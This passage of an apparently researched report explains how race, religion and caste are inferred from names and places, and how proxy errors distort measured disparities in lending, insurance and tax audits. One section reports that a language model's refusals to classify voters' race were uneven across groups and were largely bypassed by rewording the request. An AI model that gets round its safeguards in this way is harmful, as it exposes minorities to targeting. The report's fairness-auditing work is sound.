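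The symbol ∝ means that the auditor again scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the borrower's first name is four times as common among white Americans, and twice as common among Hispanic Americans, as it is among Black Americans. The products become 2.00, 2.70 and 0.20, and the estimated chance that the borrower is Black falls from 82% to 55%.

BIFSG assumes that first name, surname and area are independent within a group. That is doubtful too, because parents with a Vietnamese surname are more likely than other Asian Americans to choose a Vietnamese first name. The method then counts largely the same evidence twice, which pushes its estimated probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

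The Census Bureau published no recent table of first names by race until April 2026, when it released one with 53,616 names. Before then, *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) filled part of the gap with a list of 4,250 first names drawn from mortgage applications. Mortgage applicants' answers about their race helped others guess the race of borrowers whom lenders are not allowed to ask.

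### Why auditors keep the probabilities

Suppose 100 borrowers have the surname and area in the first example. About 82 of them are Black, 15 white and three Hispanic. An auditor who assigns each borrower to the most likely group records all 100 as Black and gets 18 wrong. An auditor who instead adds up the probabilities gets totals of 82, 15 and three. The second auditor does not know which 18 borrowers are not Black, but does not need to know that to estimate the totals.

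BISG was meant to estimate group totals. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* states that the method is not designed to assign a race to individual records, and the study adds up probabilities to estimate the racial make-up of injured workers in Washington State. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) compared assigning each voter to the likeliest group with averaging the probabilities, using Florida's voter file. Assigning voters overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Even when the probabilities give good totals, they can distort comparisons of outcomes between groups.

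Keeping probabilities protects the people in the file less than it might seem to, because anyone who obtains the file can pick the most probable group in each row or search for everyone with a probability above 95%. That search would mostly find people with distinctive surnames who live among others of the same group.

### What language models add

Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text in which names appear alongside mentions of race, religion and nationality. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (January 2026), Dasanaike tested how well this training lets them classify people by race. Florida and North Carolina record the race that voters state when they register, so he could check the answers. He drew 10,000 voters from each state, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best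 of six models, classified 83.8% correctly in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina. BISG classified 68.2% and 68.9% correctly, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The comparison favoured Gemini, the language model, because it received each voter's full name and county, while BISG received only the surname and county. BISG is also more accurate with smaller areas. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found that using census tracts, which are roughly neighbourhoods, instead of counties raised BISG's accuracy in North Carolina from 70.7% to 74.1%. In October, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) reported a test that gave BISG first and middle names as well. BISG's accuracy in Florida rose to 78.0%, and Gemini's lead shrank from almost 16 percentage points to about six.

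| Voters in Florida classified correctly | BISG, surname and county | BISG with first and middle names | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| All | 68.2% | 78.0% | 83.8% |

Gemini's remaining lead comes entirely from Black and Asian voters. The equal group sizes also make every method less accurate than it would be on a typical American list, because white people's names are generally the easiest to classify. In a sample of 1,000 local elected officials, about 65% of them white, Gemini classified 90.4% correctly and BISG 84.5%.

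Gemini's accuracy at inferring ethnicity in Florida was still 82.8% without the county. Deleting addresses from a list of names therefore gives little protection, because someone who has the list no longer needs them to sort it by ethnicity.

Language models also make somewhat different mistakes from BISG. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records*, showed that BISG tends to label minority voters in wealthy areas as white. Dasanaike's January paper found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest areas and more than 65% in its richest, while Gemini's errors showed no clear trend with income. His October paper, which covered more states, found a smaller improvement. Language models nearly halved the link between area income and misclassification for Black voters but did not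 reduce it for Hispanic voters.

The models are unlikely to have achieved such high accuracy by memorising voter files, although North Carolina posts its file online. In the October paper, they also beat BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, which never post their files publicly, and they did equally well on invented names and on people who had registered after the models' training ended.

That paper compared 35 models on 2,000 voters from each of the four states. Thirty beat surname-only BISG in every state, but at the lowest reasoning setting only Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat the version with first and middle names in every state. More advanced models were not reliably better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state, and GPT-5.4 mini, when set to reason at length, labelled 91% of a balanced sample as white. Two of DeepSeek's open-weight models, which anyone with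 enough computing power can download and run, came within a point of the stronger version of BISG in every state.

### Religious sects and castes

Lebanon's voter file records each person's religious sect. Dasanaike's January paper tested Gemini on 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects, and it classified 64.3% correctly, against about 14% for random guessing. Accuracy varied widely by sect. Gemini identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, 86.4% of Shia, 77.0% of Maronites and 76.8% of Sunnis, but only 55.2% of Druze and 45.2% of Roman Orthodox voters. For Roman Catholics the figure was 12.2%, slightly worse than chance. Armenian names are distinctive, whereas the smaller Christian sects share many names with larger ones. Overall accuracy in the October paper was similar, at 66.5%.

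India reserves some parliamentary seats for members of the Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities) and others for members of the Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities). Gemini correctly classified 129 of 130 members from these seats as belonging to one group or the other. These members are public figures whose constituencies reveal their group, so the result may partly reflect what the model had learned about them as individuals.

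Ordinary people's castes were harder to infer. Choosing among four official categories, Gemini was right for 74.0% of names in land records from the state of Bihar and 57.0% of village council heads in Rajasthan. Many families in Bihar have surnames that denote a caste, and Gemini identified 97.3% of Scheduled Caste landowners there. In Rajasthan, where names are less indicative of caste, it identified 48.0% of Scheduled Caste council heads.

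Dasanaike also compared estimated totals with censuses in six countries. Gemini's estimates of India's religious make-up were off by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Its estimate for Armenia's Yezidi minority was 1.0% of voters, close to the census figure of 1.2%, although 1.0% of a sample of 500 to 1,000 people is only five to ten names. It underestimated Costa Rica's Indigenous population, at 0.2% compared with 2.4% in the census, because most Indigenous Costa Ricans have Spanish names.

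### Name lists in place of census tables

A language model's one-word answer gives an auditor no reliable probability. *lBISG*, which Chasalow and colleagues published in November 2026, instead has the model list up to 1,000 typical surnames for each group. Other software then sorts all the surnames in a file into clusters by how closely they resemble the names on each list. Finally, the method compares places to work out how common each cluster is within each group.

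Suppose a cluster accounts for 26% of residents in a town that is 80% group A and 20% group B, and for 11% in a town that is 30% A and 70% B. If *a* and *b* are the shares of each group with a surname in the cluster, then:

$$0.8a + 0.2b = 0.26 \qquad\qquad 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.11$$

The only solution is *a* = 0.32 and *b* = 0.02, so a member of A is 16 times as likely as a member of B to have such a surname. The method solves many such equations at once and uses the results in Bayes' rule. It requires data on where the groups live, but not on how people with each surname describe themselves.

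Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. It came close to ordinary BISG for white voters in both states and for Hispanic voters in Florida, but did worse for Black and Asian voters. The list of Asian surnames was weak. For example, it included Lee, although most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black.

They also applied the method to 3.66 million Lebanese voters. It ranked Muslim and Druze voters very accurately but did poorly on the smaller Christian sects. Much of the accuracy came from knowing where people lived, because most Lebanese towns and villages have one dominant sect. Lebanon has held no census since 1932, partly for fear of reviving conflict over the size of each sect, so the national totals are uncertain. But the government's electoral roll lists every voter's sect, so the researchers could still calculate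 each place's make-up.

In a third test, the researchers used names and each county's total Asian population to try to distinguish Chinese from Japanese residents in the 1900 US census. Their estimates of each group's share by county had a 0.96 correlation with the true figures. In 1942 the army relied on the Census Bureau to learn where Japanese Americans lived. This test suggests that someone with a list of names and counties, and published totals for all Asian residents, could now estimate where Japanese Americans live, at least by county.

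### Models that decline to classify

Some language models often decline to guess a person's race. Pipal and colleagues asked three models to classify about 18,000 North Carolina voters. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer for only 50.5% of them. It refused outright for 21% and mostly answered "Unknown" for the rest. It correctly classified 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest rate of any tool in the study, but those voters had names that were easier to classify. Pyethnicity, a free program trained on voter files, was right for 90.0% of the voters that both tools labelled.

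Haiku labelled 82% of Hispanic voters but only 25% of Black voters, and the Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were older than average. An auditor who analysed only the labelled people would therefore be studying an unrepresentative group.

The refusals did not protect people much either. When Haiku labelled a voter as Black, it was right 95.8% of the time, the highest figure for any tool in the study, so someone looking for Black voters would get a short list with few mistakes. Rewording the request raised the share of voters it labelled from 1% to 82%. Haiku also declined more often for some groups than others, which let Pipal and colleagues use its refusals to improve BISG's guesses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7% of the same voters, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which ran on a laptop, labelled 95.6%.

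### How people have used inferred ethnicity

Most published uses of these methods are attempts to measure unfairness. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* lists research on racial disparities in lending, policing, eviction and voter turnout, and Greengard and Gelman describe federal voting rights cases that relied on BISG. Such research would be unlikely to uncover covert targeting, so the lack of reported cases in it is weak evidence that such targeting is rare.

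Companies were selling inferred ethnicity long before language models. *Triangulating Differential Nonresponse by Race in a Telephone Survey*, a health study from 2007, used a firm called Ethnic Technologies to code 27,944 women by race from their names and postcodes. The firm returned a single racial code for 26,979 of them.

The best-known case in advertising involved online behaviour instead of names. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", which the company inferred from what users liked and read. ProPublica bought an advertisement aimed at house hunters that excluded people with African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinities, and Facebook approved it. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later settled a US government case over discrimination in housing advertisements. Greengard and Gelman report that, as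 part of the settlement, Meta introduced a system based on BISG to reduce racial bias in who sees advertisements. The system used inferred ethnicity to check whether Meta's own software was excluding people.

The Associated Press reported in 2011 that New York City police reviewed people who changed their names, and ran background checks on those whose names sounded Arabic or suggested a link to a Muslim country. Officers could do this without software, and could open a file on someone even if they were wrong about that person's religion.

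L2, which supplied voter files to Dasanaike and Imai, also sells data to American candidates and parties. In Florida and North Carolina those files include the race voters stated, so a campaign there doesn't need to infer it. Elsewhere a campaign could infer ethnicity from the names. Dasanaike obtained complete voter rolls for countries including Uganda and Nepal, mostly from election commission websites and online archives, and used small samples for research. Someone who wanted to find the voters of one ethnic group could start from the same files.

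### Whether declining to collect ethnicity protects anyone

Cheap inference strengthens the case for collecting ethnicity openly. Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 to have a hosted model classify some 40,000 names. If anyone can sort a list so cheaply, an organisation that leaves ethnicity off its forms deprives its auditor of accurate data without keeping ethnicity secret. Dasanaike presents inference as a way to fill the gap in countries that prohibit the collection of ethnic data, such as France, or avoid it for political reasons, such as Turkey. EU law generally treats an inferred ethnicity much like a stated one, so an auditor in France would still need a legal ground to infer it. Someone acting in secret would ignore the law, so the rules would mostly restrain people trying to measure discrimination.

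This argument applies only to attributes that can be inferred from names. Whether someone is gay, disabled or HIV-positive can almost never be inferred that way. Other data may hint at these facts, but an employer that doesn't record them still keeps back information that names would not reveal. Even for ethnicity and religion, how much protection people get from leaving the information out depends on their group. Omitting sect from a Lebanese form does little to protect an Armenian Orthodox applicant but much more to protect a Roman Catholic one.

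Individual guesses are also often wrong, especially when someone is searching for a small group. Suppose 2% of a city's 100,000 residents belong to a minority, and a tool correctly flags 80% of them but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. It flags 1,600 members of the minority and 2,940 other people, so nearly two-thirds of the people flagged are not members. Guesses can be unreliable even when the stated confidence is high. In the 1900 census test, only 73% of the people the method rated about 97% likely to be Japanese actually were.

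How far such errors protect people depends on what the list is for. An official who must justify each decision to a court needs better evidence than a surname. Someone sending threats, or messages meant to discourage a minority from voting, can use a list that is mostly wrong, and the people flagged by mistake are harmed too. Among Lebanese voters with an estimated 98% chance of being Armenian Orthodox, a quarter were not, but most of those belonged to other Armenian churches, so the mistake would make no difference to someone targeting Armenians. In the 1900 test, county estimates were accurate despite errors in individual guesses, and such estimates may be all that someone needs to locate a community.

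The stronger reply is that a stated label is better evidence than a guess. The EEOC could have run a surname tool on the University of Pennsylvania's staff directory, but it went to court for membership lists and complaints, which suggests that it expected those records to be more informative. A person can plausibly deny a guess, but not an answer they gave on a form. Stated labels also expose the people whom inference misses. In Dasanaike's Florida sample, Gemini failed to identify 18% of Black voters and 27% of Asian voters.

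An inferred column exposes people less, because a thief who steals customers' names and addresses could produce much the same column in an afternoon. The greater concern is that audits make inference routine. The CFPB published its code for anyone to use, and Chasalow and colleagues have added their method to a free software package. By contrast, *Ethnicity estimation using family naming practices* describes a tool for England and Wales that its developers release only for research that benefits the public, after an application and review. Restricting one tool achieves less now that a general-purpose language model can do similar work.

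Inside an organisation, though, the obstacles to targeting are often approval and setup rather than technical difficulty. A bank's marketing staff who wanted to sort customers by race would have to get someone to approve the idea, find the software and connect it to the customer database. A bank that audits its loans every year has already done all three, so its marketing staff would need only access to the results.

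## How proxy errors distort the measured disparity

Adding up BISG's probabilities can give a good estimate of each group's size, but an audit needs to know how often a system approves or rejects each group's members, which is harder to estimate. A proxy that classifies most people correctly can still give the wrong rates, because everyone it misclassifies counts towards another group's figures.

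Suppose a lender denies 10% of its white applicants and 20% of its Black applicants, a gap of ten percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race labels the applicants by name and address. Of the people labelled white, 90% are white, and of the people labelled Black, 75% are Black. If the lender treats mislabelled applicants like everyone else of their race, the auditor finds these denial rates:

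$$\text{labelled white: } 0.90 \times 10\% + 0.10 \times 20\% = 11\%$$

$$\text{labelled Black: } 0.75 \times 20\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 17.5\%$$

The measured gap is 6.5 points instead of the true ten because each label covers a mixture of the two groups. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two accuracy figures minus one, here 0.90 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65. A larger sample would make the 6.5 more precise but no closer to ten. An auditor who knew both accuracy figures could divide the measured gap by 0.65 to recover the true gap, but only if the errors were unrelated to the lender's decisions.

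### Errors that follow income or neighbourhood

That condition often fails. For example, BISG tends to label Black people in wealthy areas as white, and people in those areas also tend to get loans more easily. Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants, 7,700 of them white and 2,300 Black. The auditor labels 8,000 people white, of whom 800 are Black, and 2,000 people Black, of whom 500 are white. The table shows how the measured disparity depends on the lender's decisions about those 1,300 mislabelled people.

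| How the lender treats mislabelled applicants | Denial rate, labelled white | Denial rate, labelled Black | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like others of their race | 11.0% | 17.5% | 6.5 points |
| Denies 10% of the Black ones and 20% of the white ones | 9.4% | 24.0% | 14.6 points |
| Denies 30% of the Black ones and 10% of the white ones | 12.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 points |

In every row, the proxy classifies 87% of applicants correctly and the true gap is ten points. The middle row could arise if the mislabelled Black applicants live in wealthy areas, the mislabelled white applicants live in poor ones, and the lender's decisions follow the neighbourhood. The last row could arise if Black applicants in expensive areas ask for larger loans and the lender rejects more of these applicants. An auditor who knew only that the proxy was 87% accurate could not tell which row applied.

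### Assigning groups or weighting by probability

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analysed two ways to turn probabilities into a disparity. The threshold estimator assigns a person to a group if the probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 80%, and drops everyone whose probabilities are all lower. The weighted estimator keeps everyone and splits each person between groups. A borrower with an 82% chance of being Black counts as 0.82 of a Black borrower. If *p* is each person's probability of belonging to group *r*, and *Y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, then:

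$$\text{weighted approval rate for group } r = \frac{\sum_i p_{ir}\,Y_i}{\sum_i p_{ir}}$$

This example compares the estimators in two hypothetical neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. Group A makes up 70% of the richer neighbourhood and 30% of the poorer one, and group B makes up the rest. The auditor knows only where people live. With a 50% cut-off, the threshold estimator assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poorer one to group B. The first two rows below use Chen and colleagues' invented approval rates, and the last reverses which group has the higher approval rate among people in the same neighbourhood.

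| Approval rates | True gap in A's favour | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100%, poorer area 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Richer: A 70%, B 80%. Poorer: A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Richer: A 80%, B 70%. Poorer: A 30%, B 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

The threshold estimator exaggerates the gap in all three cases because it treats the difference between the neighbourhoods as the difference between the groups. The weighted estimator is exactly right when neighbours get the same treatment. It comes out too high when B does better than its neighbours in A, and too low when B does worse. Chen and colleagues proved that with enough data, its error for each group's rate approaches:

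$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\text{membership of } r,\; Y \mid \text{proxy data})\right]}{P(\text{membership of } r)}$$

The covariance is positive if members of the group are approved more often than other people with the same name and address, and negative if they are approved less often. The weighted estimator therefore understates the gap if a lender denies Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same surname on the same street. This is a serious weakness because many people would regard that pattern as the clearest sign of discrimination.

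The covariance is zero when the proxy data include everything that determines the decision. An auditor can sometimes arrange this for an algorithm by estimating race from all of the algorithm's inputs, not only names and addresses. That requires accurate race probabilities for each combination of inputs, which census tables don't supply.

Chen and colleagues also tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. With the applicant's census tract as the only proxy, the threshold estimator overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the weighted estimator understated them. Raising the threshold estimator's cut-off from 50% to 90% increased both the overstatement and the share of applicants excluded, which rose from 6.5% to 63%. The error was smaller at the 50% cut-off because two opposing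 errors happened to offset each other in these data, so the lower cut-off isn't necessarily safer.

### When the data give only a range

In the middle row of the neighbourhood example, the lender approves 73 of the 100 applicants in the richer area and 27 of the 100 in the poorer one. An auditor who knows only those totals and each area's make-up can calculate only a range for the gap between A and B. In the richer area, the 70 members of A received at least 43 of the 73 approvals, since B has only 30 members there, and at most 70. In the poorer area, the 30 members of A received between 0 and 27. A's overall approval rate could therefore be as low as 43%, with B's at 57%, or as high as 97%, with B's at 3%. The gap could be anything from 14 points in B's favour to 94 points in A's.

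*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that this problem is general. The auditor has one dataset that links proxies to decisions and another that links proxies to race, but none that links race to decisions. Except under unrealistically strong conditions, many different disparities fit both datasets equally well. The paper gives methods for calculating the full range of possible disparities and calls any single estimate "fundamentally spurious".

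A better proxy narrows the range. If surnames showed that an area's residents were almost all from one group or the other, the auditor would have much less freedom in dividing the approvals between the groups. If the range excludes zero, the auditor can conclude without further assumptions that a disparity exists. But the range is often too wide to be useful, and narrowing it then requires an assumption about how race, names and decisions are related.

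### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues proposed such an assumption in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2024). Among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics, surname should be unrelated to the outcome. A white voter called Smith, for example, should be no more likely to be a Democrat than a white neighbour called Thomas. Their method is called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE).

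Suppose that in one area, 80% of applicants with one surname are Black and the lender denies 18% of them. Only 20% of applicants with another surname are Black, and the lender denies 12% of those. Everyone else is white. If *b* and *w* are the denial rates for Black and white applicants, the assumption implies:

$$0.8b + 0.2w = 0.18 \qquad\qquad 0.2b + 0.8w = 0.12$$

The solution is *b* = 20% and *w* = 10%, a gap of ten points. If equal numbers of people had each surname, the weighted estimator would give 16.8% and 13.2%, a gap of only 3.6 points. Real data contain thousands of surnames, and solving the equations directly can produce impossible answers, such as a negative denial rate. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100% and can share information between areas.

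McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on party registration in North Carolina's voter file. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. Using the same race probabilities, the most widely used BISG estimator estimated a gap of 24.1 points and BIRDiE estimated 48.5.

The assumption fails if decision-makers react to names. An employer who rejects applicants because their names sound Black treats people of the same race differently according to surname, so BIRDiE would misestimate the disparity. The assumption can also fail because racial categories are broad. Asian Americans with Indian surnames may have different incomes from those with Vietnamese surnames, and so different loan outcomes, for reasons connected with their families' countries of origin. McCartan and colleagues suggest using extra data on names and more specific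 ethnic groups to reduce that problem.

The best estimator therefore depends on how the decisions are made. If a manager sees only a written application, and the proxy uses everything on it, weighting by probability should work. If the manager never sees names but can learn applicants' race in other ways, BIRDiE is the better choice. For auditors who can get stated race for some people, *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) proposes including the outcome itself in the information used to estimate race.

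### Car insurance premiums and small-business loans

Many regulators and companies use regression, a statistical method that can compare groups while adjusting for factors such as age. Xin and colleagues tested what happens when analysts treat inferred race as actual race in a regression. They took about 1.85 million North Carolina voters in 100 zip codes and assigned each the average car insurance premium quoted for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. They then labelled each voter with their most probable racial group, based on first name, surname and zip code.

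The labels were about as accurate as those in the invented lending example. Of the people labelled white, 86.1% were white, and 73.9% of those labelled Black were Black. But nearly a third of Black voters were labelled white. The table gives the average extra monthly premium for each group compared with white voters. The middle column isolates the effect of mixing groups by assigning each voter the average premium for their stated race before sorting voters by inferred race.

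| Group | Stated race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

If the labelling errors had only mixed racial groups together, they would have cut the Black–white difference by about a third, but the audit with inferred race overstated it by 29%. The errors varied with the racial make-up of each zip code and were also related to premiums. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the difference was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with stated race ($1.74).

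The premiums were quotes for an imaginary driver, not what the voters paid, so the study tests the method rather than any insurer. They depended only on zip code, age and sex. Weighting by probability would probably have worked better here than assigning labels, because the proxy already included zip code, the main way race could affect the price.

In small-business lending, by contrast, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors* that proxy errors made racial disparities in loan approval look 43% smaller. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the rounded gaps as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with race estimated from images, for applications made through the online marketplace Lendio from 2017 to 2019. Both figures rely on guesses of race, although the images probably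 gave better ones.

Greenwald and colleagues also predict that proxies would change who gets loans if regulators used them to judge lenders. A lender trying to improve its figures would gain most by approving applicants whom the proxy classifies as Black, and would gain little by approving Black applicants in affluent areas whom it classifies as white. They estimate that using self-identified race instead would increase lending to Black borrowers and shift lending towards affluent areas.

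A more accurate proxy reduces these errors but doesn't guarantee a correct disparity. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, report that their company's model labelled 17.8% of non-white voters as white, compared with 28.0% for BISG. They withdrew an earlier BISG figure of 41.8% because it came from a different experiment. Even at 17.8%, an auditor has to find out whether the mislabelled people's outcomes differ from those of others in their group.

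### The Ally Financial settlement

The best-known dispute over these methods began with car loans that dealers arranged and then sold to Ally Financial and its subsidiary Ally Bank. Ally let dealers charge more than the interest rate it had set for a borrower's risk, and paid them for the markup. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department announced that Ally would pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties because this policy had harmed more than 235,000 minority borrowers. Ally accepted the consent order (CFPB, 2013) without admitting or denying the findings.

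The CFPB had estimated the borrowers' race with BISG, and critics soon argued that the method inflated disparities. A 2014 study for a finance industry association compared inferred with recorded race in mortgage data and found that inferred race tended to exaggerate the gaps. Later academic work on mortgages found the same. Xin and colleagues cite as part of the controversy a November 2015 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee with "junk science" in its title.

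The mortgage studies gave good reason to doubt the Ally estimate, but they could not show that it was too high. Chen and colleagues later found that the direction of the error depends on how outcomes vary between and within neighbourhoods, and dealers' markups may vary differently from mortgage approvals. Checking the Ally figure directly would have required the borrowers' stated race, which nobody had.

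The payments raised a further problem, because an estimate accurate enough for a total may still misclassify thousands of individuals. The agencies said they would identify victims from loan data, according to the CFPB's *Ally to repay $80 million to consumers it discriminated against*. Critics in Congress objected that money would go to white borrowers whom BISG had mislabelled. The CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages* explains that an administrator contacted potentially eligible people in 2015 to confirm that they qualified. A loan qualified only if at least one borrower was African American, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander and had been overcharged.

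The administrator identified about 301,000 borrowers and co-borrowers on about 235,000 loans. That closely matches the 2013 figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because the search for victims also began with Ally's loan data. Contacting people could remove white borrowers from the list if they answered honestly, but it could not help Black borrowers whom the method had labelled white, because the administrator never contacted them.

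Ally paid roughly $38.9 million on top of the $80 million, according to Legal Newsline's *Ally Financial pays $80 million to consumers over discriminatory practices allegations*. In May 2018 President Trump signed a congressional resolution rejecting the CFPB's guidance on this kind of car lending, but it didn't settle whether the statistical estimate had been right.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

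In a later study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues gave a range for the disparity and tested the assumptions behind it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns to check whether people owe more than they reported. They examined about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected about 780,000 for ordinary audits. Because the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood.

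Kallus and colleagues' range was too wide to show even whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. The researchers therefore combined two estimators that tend to err in opposite directions. One was the weighted estimator. The other fits a straight line to audit rates at each probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. If *D* is the true difference in audit rates, *Y* is whether the IRS audited the return, *B* is whether the taxpayer is Black and *b* is the estimated probability, then with enough data the two estimates approach:

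$$D_{\text{weighted}} = D - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, B \mid b)]}{\operatorname{Var}(B)} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{line}} = D + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, b \mid B)]}{\operatorname{Var}(b)}$$

The weighted estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black. The linear estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more often. This could happen if people with distinctively Black names in mostly Black areas are also poorer, because the IRS audits some low-income groups heavily. If both conditions hold, the true disparity lies between the two estimates.

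To check the conditions, Treasury economists matched tax records to North Carolina voter files, which supplied the stated race of about 2.5 million taxpayers. Both conditions held, and data from six other states gave similar results. The matching created the kind of sensitive file that the IRS had avoided keeping. The economists did it in a closed computing environment, left out political party, and gave the outside researchers only anonymised results.

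| Taxpayers | Difference in audit rates, Black minus non-Black | Black rate as a multiple of non-Black rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 to 1.34 points | 2.9 to 4.7 |
| Claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit | 1.96 to 2.90 points | 2.9 to 4.4 |

Only about 0.5% of all returns faced an audit, so a difference of one percentage point is large. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Among people who didn't claim it, the difference was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points. The upper figure is less certain because the researchers could not confirm both conditions for that group, and the true difference in the North Carolina sample was slightly larger than the line's estimate.

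Software chose most of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, and it didn't use race. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity to the IRS's use of this software to look for people who had claimed too much in credits. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim. The largest sums of unpaid tax came mostly from non-Black claimants who had hidden business income. In simulations that chose returns by total unpaid tax, the IRS audited Black claimants less often than others and found more money, although each audit cost more.

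After an early version of the study appeared in January 2023, the IRS did its own investigation. That May its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than expected. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on the EITC and some other credits, which it could do without learning any taxpayer's race.

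### What to report when group membership is inferred

An auditor should first explain how the audit inferred race and which estimator it used, because lenders have no common practice. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model*, which draws on 35 interviews, found wide variation in how lenders test for discrimination. The audit report should also say what share of people the proxy could not classify, and whether the auditor dropped them. A threshold estimate that leaves out 63% of applicants describes a different population from a weighted estimate that includes everyone.

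An audit should report its main result as a range, along with the assumption that produced it. The tax study could present its two estimates as limits because the researchers had tested both conditions on people whose race they knew. Without such a test, the true disparity may lie outside the two estimates. An auditor who has stated race for a sample should report how often the proxy is right for each group, and whether the people it gets wrong have different outcomes. A sample from one state or one product may not represent other states or products.

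If no such sample exists, the auditor can show how much errors of a given size could change the measured disparity. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this. In the lending example, the lender denied 1,230 of its 10,000 applicants. Suppose the probabilities correctly put the number of Black applicants at 2,300 but imply that only 368 of the people denied were Black. The weighted denial rates are then 16.0% for Black applicants and 11.2% for white applicants, a gap of 4.8 points. If the estimated Black share of denied applicants could be off by five percentage points in either direction, the true gap could be anywhere from 1.3 to 8.3 points.

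Reaching the true gap of ten points in that example would take an error of about 7.5 percentage points. The auditor therefore has to justify the assumed error as well as state it. It also helps to report the size of error that would reduce the gap to zero, so readers can judge whether it is plausible.

Auditors need to check the proxy separately when they measure the tool's mistakes. A proxy that gives a reasonable selection rate may give a poor false positive rate, because the false positive rate is calculated only from honest applicants. To compare false positive rates, for instance, the auditor has to consider how wrong the race probabilities are among honest applicants the tool flagged, and separately among honest applicants it cleared.

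Xin and colleagues recommend treating proxy-based tests as diagnostic tools, not definitive measures of discrimination. A large estimated gap is a good reason to examine the system's rules, as the tax researchers did, or to ask a sample of people their race. If the result will decide who receives compensation, people should be able to state their own group, including those the proxy placed in the group that isn't due a payment.

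## Computing disparities without pooling the records

To check the estimated racial disparity in tax audits, Treasury economists had to put taxpayers' race and audit results in the same file. Such a file would be more useful to a thief, a curious employee or an enforcement agency than either half alone. But a bias auditor needs only a few totals for each group, and several methods can produce those totals without letting anyone see names, groups and outcomes together. The simplest relies on an organisation that everyone trusts. Others use secure computation, cryptographic methods that let parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.

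### A trusted third party

Suppose a housing agency knows which applicants it approved, and a health service knows their ethnicity. Each sends its file to an independent statistics office, which matches the records, counts the approvals in each ethnic group, returns the counts and deletes the joined file. Neither the agency nor the health service sees the other's records. Statistics Netherlands did much the same for the DUO audit, except that it already held the data on students' origins.

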